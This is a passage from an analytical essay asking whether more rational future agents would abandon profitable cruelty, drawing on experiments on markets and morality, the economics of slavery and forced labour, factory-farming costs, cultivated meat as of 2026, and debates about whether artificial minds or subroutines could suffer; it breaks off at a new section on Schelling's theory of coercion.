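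Recent surveys fit a modest version of the thesis. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) questioned 64,000 people in 60 countries and found that universalism varies with how a society organises its economy, politics and religion. But within a country, kinder people don't always like markets more. Czeglédi (2026) examines this in *Why Do Prosocial People Dislike Markets in Some Countries and Like Them in Others?* He studies opinions about markets, which people may hold for reasons unrelated to how markets have affected their behaviour.

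### Mice, leprosy patients and the price of harm

Slavery and factory farming raise the different question of how people who trade with each other treat somebody outside the bargain. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested this with mice. Each participant was entrusted with a healthy young mouse that could expect to live about two years, according to the instructions quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013). Some participants chose between the mouse's life and 10 euros. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to divide 20 euros, and if they struck a deal the mouse died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved.

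Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In the two-person market, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. In a market with many buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell much further. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction lowers moral standards. Breyer and Weimann (2015) replied in *Of morals, markets and mice* that this conclusion was unfounded for at least four reasons, and that the results, if anything, supported the opposite conclusion.

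The most informative reply was a new experiment, reported in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020). Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir noticed that in the earlier experiment, the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders played ten rounds, so the repetition could have caused the gap. They therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately, using 666 students in Zurich. If participants took money for themselves, up to 20 Swiss francs, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

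| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two-person market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The gap between one round of individual choice and ten rounds of trading is 33 percentage points, somewhat larger than the 26 points in the mouse experiment. But when the number of rounds is the same, the market makes no significant difference.

Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams used each person's lowest price from any round in the ten-round versions. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in on each round would have a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten, without becoming any less moral. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, they got about 57% in both ten-round groups, still well above 41%, so repetition probably has some effect of its own. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that people who make a decent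 choice in one round may feel permitted to make a worse one later.

If the effect is real, it may bear more on the historical record than the original claim about markets did, because a slaveholder or the manager of a factory farm faces the same choice every day for years. But ten rounds in a laboratory, only one of which counts for payment, are weak evidence about a lifetime of habit.

A much larger project shows that a single experiment can settle little. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design tests of whether competition affects morality, then ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. This means a random person from the non-competitive group would behave better than a random person from the competitive group about 52% of the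 time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Results varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated average and spread, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of reasonable designs.

These experiments count against the idea that putting people in a market quickly and reliably makes them kinder to outsiders. They also give little support to the opposite fear, that a market quickly corrupts them. They don't refute Montesquieu, because he was writing about changes over generations and the participants traded for minutes.

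### The Atlantic slave trade

Critics of the doux commerce thesis usually point to the Atlantic slave trade. According to estimates in the Slave Voyages database, ships bound for the Americas took aboard about 12.5 million Africans. The captives were the goods, and traders didn't need their consent or their business. Montesquieu ridiculed the economic motive elsewhere in *The Spirit of the Laws*, in a mock defence of slavery that includes the argument that sugar would otherwise be too expensive.

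Slave traders had to be able to trust each other. In "Trust, Pawnship, and Atlantic History" (1999), the historians Paul Lovejoy and David Richardson describe how credit worked at Old Calabar, a port in what is now Nigeria. British captains handed over goods in advance, and African merchants gave them people, often their own relatives, as security. If the promised slaves did not arrive, the captain could carry the hostages away. Reputation and repeated dealing restrained both sides, much as the thesis predicts, but they also made the trade more reliable, which probably increased the number of people sold.

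Defenders answer that force is not trade. Somebody captured these people before anyone sold them, so the business began with robbery and can't show what voluntary exchange does to people. This is a fair point about what "commerce" means, and it fits the American evidence, since Posch and Raz found that mutually beneficial exchange was central to the change in culture. But it narrows the thesis a lot, because if commerce excludes force by definition, its gentleness can't explain why people with the power to use force would choose to trade instead. Law or the other side's ability to fight back could stop them from using force, but a defender of the discount would have to argue separately that future victims will have either protection.

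The thesis gives some reason to put less weight on past violence between groups that now depend on each other's business, but very little reason to do so for slavery or factory farming, where the other side could take whatever the victims tried to withhold.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that Europeans had committed every sort of injustice in distant countries with impunity because they happened to be so much stronger. He hoped that the inhabitants of those countries would one day match Europeans in courage and force, since only mutual fear could make independent nations respect each other's rights. He thought commerce would help by spreading knowledge. This hope is reasonable for human societies, which can learn to make ships and guns, but animals can't do that, and neither can any future beings whose makers keep them dependent.

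## Testing the claim that cruelty is unprofitable: slavery, forced labour and factory farming

Smith also argued that slavery lost money for the slaveholder, a claim that would support the discount more than any hope about commerce. If he was right, slavery could end without moral progress, because owners would only need to calculate their profits correctly, and agents who are very good at such calculations would have little use for it. Economists have since studied both the theory and the accounts, and most of their findings go against him.

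### Smith's case against slave labour

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith thought slave labour was "the dearest of any" in the end, though it appears to cost only the slave's keep. He argued that a person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible, so his master can get more work out of him only by violence. Smith cited the Roman writers Pliny and Columella, who both remarked that corn farming in Italy went badly once slaves did it.

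Smith thought so many people kept slaves anyway because people love to domineer and hate having to persuade their inferiors. They will therefore choose slaves over free workers wherever the law allows it and the work brings in enough to cover the expense. Sugar and tobacco brought in enough but corn didn't, so free workers did most of the farming in the English corn colonies. The Quakers of Pennsylvania had recently resolved to free their slaves, and Smith took this as proof that they didn't have many, because he thought they would never have agreed to it if slaves had been a large part of their property.

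On this account, a sugar planter spends part of his profit on the pleasure of command. This would support discounting historical cruelty, because a planter who stopped enjoying command would switch to free workers and save money. But if slavery makes him money, he will keep his slaves however mild his temper is.

Smith's evidence doesn't show which kind of planter was typical. High profits in sugar could mean that planters were rich enough to afford slavery even though free workers would have cost less, or that slavery made them rich. Competition gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. If free workers had been cheaper, a planter who hired them could have undersold his neighbours and bought up their land, but hardly anyone in the Caribbean did so in two centuries.

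### Domar's land, labour and landowners

The economist Evsey Domar's theory explains how slavery can be profitable even if Smith was right that free people work better. Domar (1969) started from a puzzle in Russian history in *The Causes of Slavery*, published the next year as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. Before 1550 the peasants were free, but a hundred years later they were serfs, bound to an estate and its owner.

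In those years Moscow was almost constantly at war. It needed a large class of soldiers and couldn't support them from taxes, so it gave them estates. The estates needed people to work them, but peasants were leaving central Russia for better land along the newly conquered Volga. Anyone who can start his own farm will work for a landowner only if he earns at least as much as he would alone, which leaves nothing for the landowner. The soldiers could live off their estates only if the government took away the peasants' right to leave, which it gradually did. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together. Any two can, and politics decides which. The American North, for example, had plenty of free land and ended up with family farms.

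He then asked when an owner would choose to free his workers. Let $P_f$ be what a free worker produces in a year and $P_s$ what a coerced worker produces. Let $W_f$ be the free worker's wage and $W_s$ the cost of keeping the coerced worker, guards included. An owner who cares only about profit will free his workers only if

$$P_f - P_s > W_f - W_s.$$

Free labour is more profitable for an employer than coerced labour only if the extra output exceeds the extra pay minus the savings on guards. Suppose a free worker produces 12 sacks of grain a year and earns 10, while a coerced worker produces 10, eats 5, and needs guards who cost 2. The employer keeps 2 sacks from the free worker and 3 from the coerced worker, so coercion is more profitable in this case.

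| Sacks per year | Free worker | Coerced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 12 | 10 |
| Goes to the worker | 10 | 5 |
| Goes on guards | 0 | 2 |
| Left for the owner | 2 | 3 |
| Owner and worker together | 12 | 8 |

The free worker is more productive, as Smith said, but freedom adds 2 sacks of output and 3 sacks of cost, so the owner keeps his worker in bondage. Coercion is socially inefficient because it wastes a third of what the two people would otherwise have between them, yet it is still profitable for the owner, who makes the decision.

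Economic growth can widen the gap. If everyone's output and free wages both double while food and guards cost the same, the owner keeps 4 sacks from a free worker and 13 from a coerced one. Domar thought nobody could tell in advance whether technical progress would favour freedom, because it raises both sides of the inequality. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seed, made slavery much more profitable. American planters probably used better techniques than Russian landlords, and they defended slavery with much greater zeal. Domar argued that slavery was more certain to end in a society with no technical progress and a growing population. Free wages there would eventually fall to bare subsistence, so ownership would save the owner nothing and the slaves would "become free provided they stay poor".

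Domar also explains why slaveholders' own complaints are poor evidence. In a working slave market, the price of a slave rises to match the profit a buyer can expect. If a coerced worker brings in 3 sacks a year and interest is 10%, buyers will pay about 30 sacks for her (ignoring deaths and births). A buyer at that price earns 10%, the same as on any other investment, because the extra profit went to whoever sold her, and he may well complain that slavery is hardly profitable.

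### The Acemoglu and Wolitzky model

The Black Death killed so many people after 1348 that land became plentiful across Europe, yet serfdom declined in the West. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little help in explaining this. The rival explanation is that peasants now had somewhere else to go. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* traces this view to the historian Michael Postan and others.

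Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which scarce labour can lead to either result. An employer offers a worker a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The worker accepts if

$$\text{expected pay} - \text{expected punishment} - \text{cost of effort} \;\ge\; \bar{u} - g.$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is how well off the worker would be if she got away, and $g$, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "guns", is the harm the employer can do to her if she refuses the job. The term covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour the employer, as well as actual guns. An employer with no guns has to offer a job at least as good as the worker's alternative. Each unit of guns makes refusing one unit worse, so he can make the job one unit worse and she will still take it.

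A numerical example shows where the waste comes from. Suppose the work succeeds three times out of four, and the employer buys 4 units of guns at a cost of 1, which lets him cut the wage for success by 4 and raise the punishment for failure by 4. The worker is worse off by 4 whatever happens. The employer saves 4 in wages when the work succeeds, or 3 on average, but gains nothing from the harsher punishment when it fails. After paying for the guns he is 2 better off, so he and the worker together are 2 worse off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker in their model, though employers still use it.

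Coercion saves an employer money only when a wage is due, and a wage is due more often when people work hard. Employers who want more effort therefore also want more coercion. As a result, a coerced worker is worse off under a more productive employer, the reverse of what usually happens in a free labour market. A market in slaves also makes the slaves worse off, because it moves them towards the employers who can get the most out of them. A good outside option protects the worker both by raising what she can demand and by making coercion less worthwhile.

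After a plague, higher food prices encourage landlords to coerce workers, but better alternatives for workers discourage it. Peasants in western Europe could run away to towns, and serfdom weakened. In eastern Europe, towns were few and weak, western buyers wanted grain, and landlords tightened their control over peasants.

The result about waste depends on the assumption that the employer can make his worker's alternatives worse. In an earlier model by Michael Chwe (1990), the employer can't do this, and coercion typically increases efficiency. The newer assumption seems closer to slavery, since slaveholders held people captive and used patrols to prevent escape, and few slaves had chosen the work over other offers.

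In the model, an employer who was better at monitoring workers might also stop beating them but profit more from keeping them captive. He punishes them because he sees only the result of their work and can't distinguish bad luck from idleness. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that with perfect monitoring, nobody would be punished. But the employer could then get the effort he wanted every time, and each unit of guns would save a full unit of wages instead of three quarters of one, so he would have reason to buy more guns.

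### Why victims rarely bought their freedom

In the grain example, if the owner frees the worker, he loses 1 sack a year and she gains 5. If she paid him 3 sacks a year for her freedom, both would be better off. Economists expect people to strike such bargains when nothing prevents them. If slaves had routinely bought their freedom this way, slavery would have ended because it was wasteful, without anyone having to think it wrong.

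Most of these workers couldn't buy their freedom with a lump sum because they had no savings. Smith wrote that whatever medieval serfs acquired belonged to their master, who could take it whenever he liked. An owner who could seize a worker's money and still keep her had little reason to free her in exchange for it. Paying out of future wages was no easier, since a freed worker could default on the debt. An owner or outside lender could prevent this only by having some hold over her, and such a hold can easily become another form of bondage. The worker usually couldn't take her owner to court if he broke his promise to free her.

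When people did buy their freedom, a law or custom usually protected the bargain. In Spanish Cuba, a practice called *coartación* let slaves have their price fixed and pay it in instalments. When Russia freed its serfs in 1861, the state advanced most of the landlords' compensation and charged the peasants for it over 49 years, officially as payment for land. Animals can't make such a bargain under any law.

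### What the cotton accounts show

The invented overseer in the background section found that whipping was profitable. Economic historians have argued about real plantations for fifty years. Most of the argument began with *Time on the Cross* (1974), in which Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that slave agriculture in the American South was 35% more efficient than family farming in the North. They attributed much of this to the gang system, in which overseers on the larger plantations drove teams of slaves through closely timed tasks.

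Critics attacked the measure, which divides the value of a farm's output by a weighted total of its land, labour and capital, so prices affect the answer. If the price of cotton rises by a fifth, a farm that grows only cotton looks 20% more efficient even if its harvest is unchanged. The economic historian Gavin Wright pointed out that the data came from the 1860 census, which recorded an exceptionally good cotton year, and that slave plantations put more of their effort into cotton than free farms did. Paul David and Peter Temin objected that if slaves worked more than free farmers, their extra work would show up in the index as efficiency. Fogel and Engerman answered that slaves worked fewer hours a year than northern farmers, but more intensely per hour.

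Planters profited, whether from a high cotton price or from driving people hard, so the dispute matters less for the discount than it seems to. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer had already calculated in 1958 that slaves earned their owners about as much as other investments would have. Domar, who sided with them, found no good evidence that American slavery was dying out before the Civil War. The efficiency index also leaves out the harm to the people who did the work. In the Acemoglu and Wolitzky model, coercion always raises effort, so high output per slave is what one would expect from a system that harmed the slaves more than it helped their owners.

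Emancipation provides a rough test of the claim that cruelty is unprofitable. Gang labour disappeared soon after the Civil War, which puzzled Fogel and Engerman. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that hours worked per head among the freed rural population fell by 28 to 37%. Planters had been getting work that free people would not do for the wages on offer.

A related dispute is over whether torture made cotton picking more productive. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode (2008) collected the records of 142 plantations and found that the average amount of cotton a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attributed most of this to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), attributed the rise to torture. In his account, overseers set each picker a quota, whipped those who fell short,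 and raised the quota once people learned to meet it. Olmstead and Rhode replied that he had misread the evidence, including their own.

Olmstead and Rhode probably have the better explanation of the growth. Planters were already whipping people in 1801, so whipping could account for a fourfold rise only if it became far more effective over sixty years. The plants, however, are known to have changed. But this doesn't show that whipping was unprofitable. It may have kept pickers close to the limit each variety allowed, and that limit rose. If better seed makes an hour of picking worth more, the owner gains more by forcing somebody to pick for another hour.

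### Rubber, silver and long-run damage

A defender of the discount could accept all this and still say that cruelty fails in the long run. Two studies of colonial forced labour measured its long-run effects.

King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he granted two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber across large areas in the north. He was a majority stakeholder in both. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), describe how the companies operated. European agents, whose pay depended on the amount of rubber collected, counted the men in each village and demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area, meeting this quota took around 10 days out of every 14. Armed sentries, recruited from elsewhere so that they would be willing to hurt the villagers,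 whipped, imprisoned or killed people who fell short, and held their families for ransom. The companies needed little investment and made enormous profits. By 1905 the rubber was nearly exhausted, and in 1906 the companies left.

Lowes and Montero measured the damage from this 14-year episode by comparing people who now live just inside the old concession borders with people just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the villages on either side were probably similar beforehand. People inside have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and are about 26% less wealthy, and their children are shorter for their age. Village chiefs inside are less likely to be elected, which fits the companies' habit of replacing uncooperative chiefs with compliant ones. People inside also trust and share with one another more than their neighbours do, perhaps because they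 have had to manage without good local government.

Melissa Dell (2010) used the same method in Peru. Under the *mita*, Spain forced more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica from 1573 until 1812. Dell found that households in the affected districts now consume about 25% less than those just outside, and that stunted growth in children is about 6 percentage points more common. But not everyone outside the boundary was free. Many worked on haciendas, large estates where conditions were often harsh too, though the owners had enough influence to get roads built. Both studies compare victims with neighbours who were also badly off, so they probably understate the total harm.

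These results are strong evidence that forced labour can damage a region for generations, but they don't show that it was a mistake for the people who profited. Suppose a company can make 100 a year for 14 years and leave the region ruined, or 40 a year forever by treating people decently. At an interest rate of 10%, the first option is worth 737 today and the second 400. At 5%, the first is still worth more, at 990 compared with 800. The second is worth more only when the rate falls to around 3%, at 1,333 compared with 1,130.

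Future agents might be more patient than Leopold's shareholders, especially if they live much longer. That would give them a reason to keep a workforce alive and productive. American slaveholders who had paid for their slaves already had this reason to some degree. But patience would give future agents no reason to care about harm that doesn't reduce output. It also doesn't help if somebody else will bear the loss. Abir's shareholders, however far-sighted, would never have had to pay for the schooling that Congolese children were missing in 2014.

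Forced labour still makes money. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, and in 2024 it put the yearly profits at \$236 billion. These figures are rough because the business is illegal and hidden, but nobody would take the legal risk if it generally lost money.

### The economics of factory farming

Factory farming is the largest current case of suffering as a by-product. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020, up from around 10 billion in 1970. More recent counts from United Nations data are above 80 billion, most of them chickens.

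Crowding hens can make a farmer more money even when each hen lays fewer eggs, because his profit depends on the cost per egg. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that farmers must treat animals well because a miserable animal produces less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cage with its share of the shed and labour costs \$24 a year, and each hen costs \$15 a year to buy and feed. Four hens in the cage lay 300 eggs each, at a cost of 7 cents an egg. With six hens, crowding reduces this to 285 eggs each, but the cost per egg drops to 6.7 cents. The farmer makes more money, though every hen is worse off. Real egg farms face the same trade-off. For years the American egg industry's own guidelines allowed a caged hen 67 square inches, less than three quarters of a sheet of letter paper.

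Breeding has worked in a similar way. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of breeds from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kilograms on average and the 2005 birds 4.2. The modern bird also needs about half as much feed for each kilogram it gains, and feed is the largest cost in raising a chicken. But fast growth strains its legs. When Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) scored the walking of 51,000 British meat chickens at about 40 days old, 27.6% walked badly and 3.3% could hardly walk. Most of these birds still reached a saleable weight. Breeders select against lameness that costs the farmer money, as when a bird dies early or can't get to its feed, but he loses nothing from pain that doesn't slow growth.

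Researchers have also measured what better conditions would cost. William Matthews and Daniel Sumner (2015) compared three ways of housing hens on one commercial American farm. Larger cages with perches and nest areas raised the cost of a dozen eggs by 13%, and an aviary, where hens can move around a whole barn, raised it by 36%. More hens died in the aviary, so extra space is an imperfect measure of welfare. For meat chickens, a 2024 study estimated that slower-growing breeds with more room would cost 37.5% more per kilogram. The European poultry industry paid for the study and opposes the change, so that figure may be too high.

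These are small sums for a rich consumer. If a dozen eggs costs a dollar to produce and a person eats 23 dozen a year, the aviary adds about \$8 to her yearly bill. But a 36% increase in production costs could bankrupt an egg producer whose competitors use cages. So a farmer who dislikes cages may keep using them, and the suffering continues even though nobody wants it. The low cost that Brauner and Grosse-Holz relied on therefore applies to buyers but not to producers.

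### Who bears the cost and who decides

In any case of profitable cruelty, past or future, the effect of greater rationality depends on who is harmed and who decides whether the practice continues. If the person who decides is also harmed, greater rationality will tend to end the practice, and the past case should lose weight. This would apply to any planter who really did pay extra for the pleasure of command. If the harm falls on others who can't leave, refuse or sue, greater rationality gives the decision-maker no reason to stop. The slaves of Mississippi, the villagers of the Congo and the hens in their cages were all in that position, so those cases should keep almost all their weight even if we assume that future agents will be good at pursuing their interests.

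The same test suggests what evidence could lower the weight. Victims might gain somewhere else to go, as western European peasants did after the plague. The humane method might become the cheaper one. Or the decision might pass to people who don't profit from the cruelty, which is part of how slavery ended in law. In 2016, when most eggs sold in the United States still came from caged hens, about 78% of Massachusetts voters voted to ban the sale of such eggs. Many of them must have been buying these cheaper eggs themselves. Their votes helped to decide the treatment of every hen that supplies the state, whereas paying extra as shoppers would have spared only a hen or two each.

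## Whether better technology removes suffering from production

In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West claimed that the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering, so people will abandon cruel methods to save effort, even when no vote forces them to. If he is right, plantations and factory farms are weak evidence about an advanced future, because they belong to a time when living bodies were the cheapest means of production.

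Farm work is his best example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks did the same work for less.

He also suggests that industrialisation helped to end American slavery by creating wealth without it. But cotton, the main slave crop, was still picked by hand when slavery ended in 1865, and cotton-picking machines did not come into commercial use until the 1940s. Before the Civil War, industrialisation affected cotton farming mainly by increasing textile mills' demand for cotton.

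### Weak bodies and suffering bodies

Jim Buhler, who writes about the long-term future, rejected West's reasoning in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* (2023). He argued that machines replaced animals because animals are physically limited, not because they suffer. A mule that felt nothing but was otherwise normal would still get tired and eat when there was no work, so a tractor would have replaced it just as quickly. Buhler therefore calls the past link between efficiency and less suffering a lucky coincidence. Future engineers might create minds without those physical limits, and the replacement of mules is no reason to expect that those minds won't suffer.

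Vasco Grilo, a commenter, objected that suffering does limit production, because a farmer loses money if conditions are so bad that too many animals die or become disabled. Grilo agreed with Buhler's reply that hens without feelings would need the same food and space to stay productive, so the limit comes from their physical needs.

This reply works less well for human slaves. People who suffer try to escape, work slowly and sometimes revolt, so slaveholders had to pay for guards. A designer of artificial workers could avoid that expense by making workers who don't mind the work, or workers who do mind but can't resist. An employer who cares only about cost would choose whichever was cheaper.

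Buhler also tentatively accepts West's claim for the past and present. This seems too generous, because breeding and antibiotics made chickens cheaper to raise but made their lives worse. Technology has tended to reduce suffering when it replaced animals, but has often increased it when it made them more productive. Buhler mentions in a footnote that future biological beings could also be redesigned for usefulness, which chicken breeders have already done to some extent.

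### The exchange over sorting algorithms

West replied with the example of quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order. The program picks one item, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each group. West overstated its efficiency when he called it provably the most efficient way to sort, since some methods need fewer comparisons, but his point still holds. He was fairly confident that quicksort doesn't suffer and that a sorting algorithm that did suffer would be less efficient. He didn't know whether the same was true of more complex algorithms, but he would have been surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it wasn't.

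Buhler was sympathetic, but thought this showed only that suffering is an inefficient way to motivate an algorithm, and that it could be useful for other reasons. He cited Baumann's work on scientific experiments in which the subject's sentience, or capacity to feel, plays a key role. Suppose a company wants to test a painkiller on simulated patients. If the simulation has to include real pain to give the right answer, a faster computer will let the company run more tests without making any of them painless. On a large enough scale, this would be an incidental s-risk in Baumann's sense, because the pain would be a side effect of collecting data.

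West found some of Baumann's examples plausible, but answered that the future would be bad on balance only if most computation involved suffering, which a few examples don't show. Buhler replied that West had given no good reason to expect technological progress to favour methods with less suffering. This was his only claim, and he wasn't predicting a bad future.

West's answer defends his conclusion that the future will be good, but it doesn't rule out an s-risk, which could arise from a tiny fraction of all computation. Buhler's argument removes a reason for optimism, but it gives no reason to expect technology to increase suffering.

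West had already become less sure of his position. Six years after his original post, he wrote in a comment elsewhere that he had "become more worried that disvalue is instrumentally useful". ("Disvalue" means whatever makes the world worse, here mainly suffering.) He suggested that the most efficient paperclip-making AI might be one that is really sad about the lack of paperclips. Buhler didn't find this example very convincing. But if sadness did make an AI system work better, suffering would be part of ordinary production and not confined to special cases like experiments.

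### Whether learning requires pain

One commenter told West in 2017 that suffering might be related to learning. West said it would surprise him if learning required it. Pain helps animals learn, and people born without the ability to feel it often injure themselves badly. But this shows only that evolution used pain, and an engineer might have other ways to make a system learn.

Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems with numerical rewards, helps to separate the two possibilities. The system tries to maximise

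$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the task never ends, adding a constant $k$ to every reward adds $k/(1-\gamma)$ to the total for every possible way of behaving. The best behaviour therefore stays the same. A programmer who has been using rewards between −10 and 0 can add 10 to all of them and teach the same lesson without any negative numbers.

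This proves that learning doesn't require negative rewards, but it may have little bearing on pain. Many of these systems learn from the difference between the actual outcome and the one they predicted. Once a system has learned to predict the higher rewards, those differences will be the same as before. If such a system could suffer, and its suffering came from outcomes that were worse than predicted, adding 10 to every reward would not reduce its suffering.

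Brian Tomasik, who has written about these questions on his website Reducing Suffering, asks whether artificial minds could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", meaning states that are all pleasant to different degrees. He says he is still very confused about this. Even if it is possible, he thinks our robot descendants are unlikely to be altruistic enough to build minds that way.

If nobody cares enough to prevent suffering in production, whether it occurs could depend on energy efficiency. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) assumes by default that a unit of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain in a mind designed to feel as much of either as possible, since both make similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making. Human pain may be more intense than human pleasure because an animal loses more future offspring through a deadly injury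 than it gains through one act of sex. An artificial mind need not have this imbalance. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that pain is much easier to cause than pleasure, and that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that evolution had linked pain to damage, and that designers didn't have to copy the link. Knutsson (2017) disputed the claim of equal efficiency, and nobody has a way to measure how efficiently energy produces either feeling.

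Even if Shulman is right, a design that uses only pleasure might not use the least energy. Suppose a robot is equally likely to score 6, 8 or 10 on a task, and its engineers make it feel better or worse depending on the score. Each unit of pleasure or pain uses one unit of energy. If the robot feels only pleasure, it could get 0, 2 or 4 units, which uses an average of 2 units of energy. If a score of 8 feels neutral, a 6 produces 2 units of pain and a 10 produces 2 units of pleasure, the average is 1.33. The differences in feeling between the three scores are the same in both designs, but the painless one uses 50% more energy. The extra energy could still be a tiny part of the robot's running costs, in which case even mild concern for the robot would justify it.

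### Whether programs can suffer at all

If computers can't suffer, West will be right about the robots he expects to replace enslaved cocoa workers, because they will feel nothing. Buhler's argument would then apply only to living beings.

Tomasik thinks even a subroutine, a part of a program that performs one task, might be able to suffer. In an introduction to what he calls "suffering subroutines" on Reducing Suffering, he writes that we can think of a sorting subroutine as a little agent whose "goal" is a sorted list. He sees no sharp boundary between humans and such simple programs, only differences in complexity. If he is right, West can't assume that quicksort doesn't suffer.

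If subroutines can suffer, a society of blissful simulated people could still contain a great deal of hidden suffering in the software that runs it. Tomasik suggests that for anyone who cares a lot about subroutines, the total amount of computation might be a better guide to future suffering than how humanely a civilisation treats its more complex minds. More efficient programs would reduce the suffering per task, but a civilisation that used the computing power this freed to run more programs could end up with more suffering overall.

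He is very undecided about how much these subroutines matter, and one of his examples shows how hard it would be to count their suffering. Twenty programs write to the same part of a disk, one after another, each overwriting the last. We can't tell from the disk whether each program "wants" its own data to stay there, in which case nineteen of them fail, or "wants" only that the disk contain some data, in which case they all succeed.

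The discount depends more on complex artificial minds that do valuable work, and the case that these minds could suffer is stronger. We can't learn from history whether they would be conscious, but it gives us some reason to distrust their owners' opinion, since the owners would save money by believing that their workers feel nothing.

### Cultivated meat in 2026

West gave no date for his prediction about cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, so the prediction can't have failed yet. The first cultivated burger cost €250,000 in 2013, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). In November 2026, the American company Upside Foods began selling cultivated chicken to California restaurants and campuses at prices it describes as comparable to those of premium organic chicken, according to Ataman's *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches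 commercial-scale launch* (2026).

That is a large fall, but premium organic chicken costs much more than the factory-farmed chicken it would have to replace. The product also contains soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil. Upside has not disclosed the share of chicken cells, but has confirmed that it is at least 10%, according to Zon.it's *Carne coltivata in otto ristoranti della California, con Thomas Keller* (2026). So the price of the blend doesn't show that cultivated cells have become as cheap as organic meat.

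Cultivated chicken is still produced in tiny volumes. Upside says its tanks can produce more than a million pounds a year, but that is their capacity, not the company's sales. UA.News' *Upside Foods plans 1 million pounds of cultivated chicken yearly* compares this with the roughly 8 billion chickens that Americans ate in 2021. At four pounds of meat per bird, a million pounds would replace 250,000 chickens, or about one in 32,000. The product is not yet in grocery stores. Private investment in the industry has fallen by 95%, and the producers Meatable and Believer Meats have closed, according to Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest* (2026).

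Italy, Hungary and eight American states have also banned the product. *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, by Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, lists the states as Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, South Dakota and Texas. The bans in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027 and South Dakota's in 2031. A federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026), and Upside and another producer, Wildtype, are challenging the Texas ban.

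West did foresee that campaigners against genetically modified food might oppose cultivated meat out of a misguided preference for what is natural. Cultural unease plays a part in the state bans, but *Meat Is Dead* (Mortazavi 2026) attributes them largely to economic protectionism. Meat producers backed the laws in Florida and Alabama (Fortune 2024), and the sponsor of Florida's bill said he wanted to protect the state's agriculture as well as food safety. This is a problem for the discount, because people who profit from a cruel method have a reason to block its replacement, and they might be better at blocking it if they were more rational.

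Cultivated meat is also a poor example of people becoming kinder through laziness. A commenter told West in 2017 that the movement behind it began with people who cared about farmed animals. Upside's founder, Uma Valeti, says he started the company to challenge the assumption that eating meat requires killing an animal, according to Food Processing's *Upside Foods Says Its Cultured Chicken Is Being Sold in California*. If the product succeeds, part of the credit will belong to people who spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on it while the cruel method was still far cheaper.

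Still, established producers don't always succeed in blocking new technology. In the 1920s, the Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors and trucks on behalf of horse breeders and others who depended on the trade. It failed because the machines saved farmers and hauliers so much money. Cultivated chicken doesn't yet save anyone money, so it lacks most of the commercial pressure that defeated the horse breeders.

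## When terror worked as a strategy: exemplary punishment and massacre

When a ruler makes some people suffer to frighten others into obeying him, better machines can't replace the suffering, because it is what frightens them. If such terror usually worked, it was a way for capable agents to get what they wanted, so assuming that future agents will be rational is little reason to discount it. If it usually failed, it was a mistake that cleverer agents might avoid.

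### The power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An army can use brute force to seize a town or kill its people, regardless of what they want. But brute force can't make people harvest a crop, pay a yearly tax or reveal where the rebels sleep, because they have to do these things themselves. Hurting them gains the army nothing directly, but it coerces them to obey because they want to avoid more pain.

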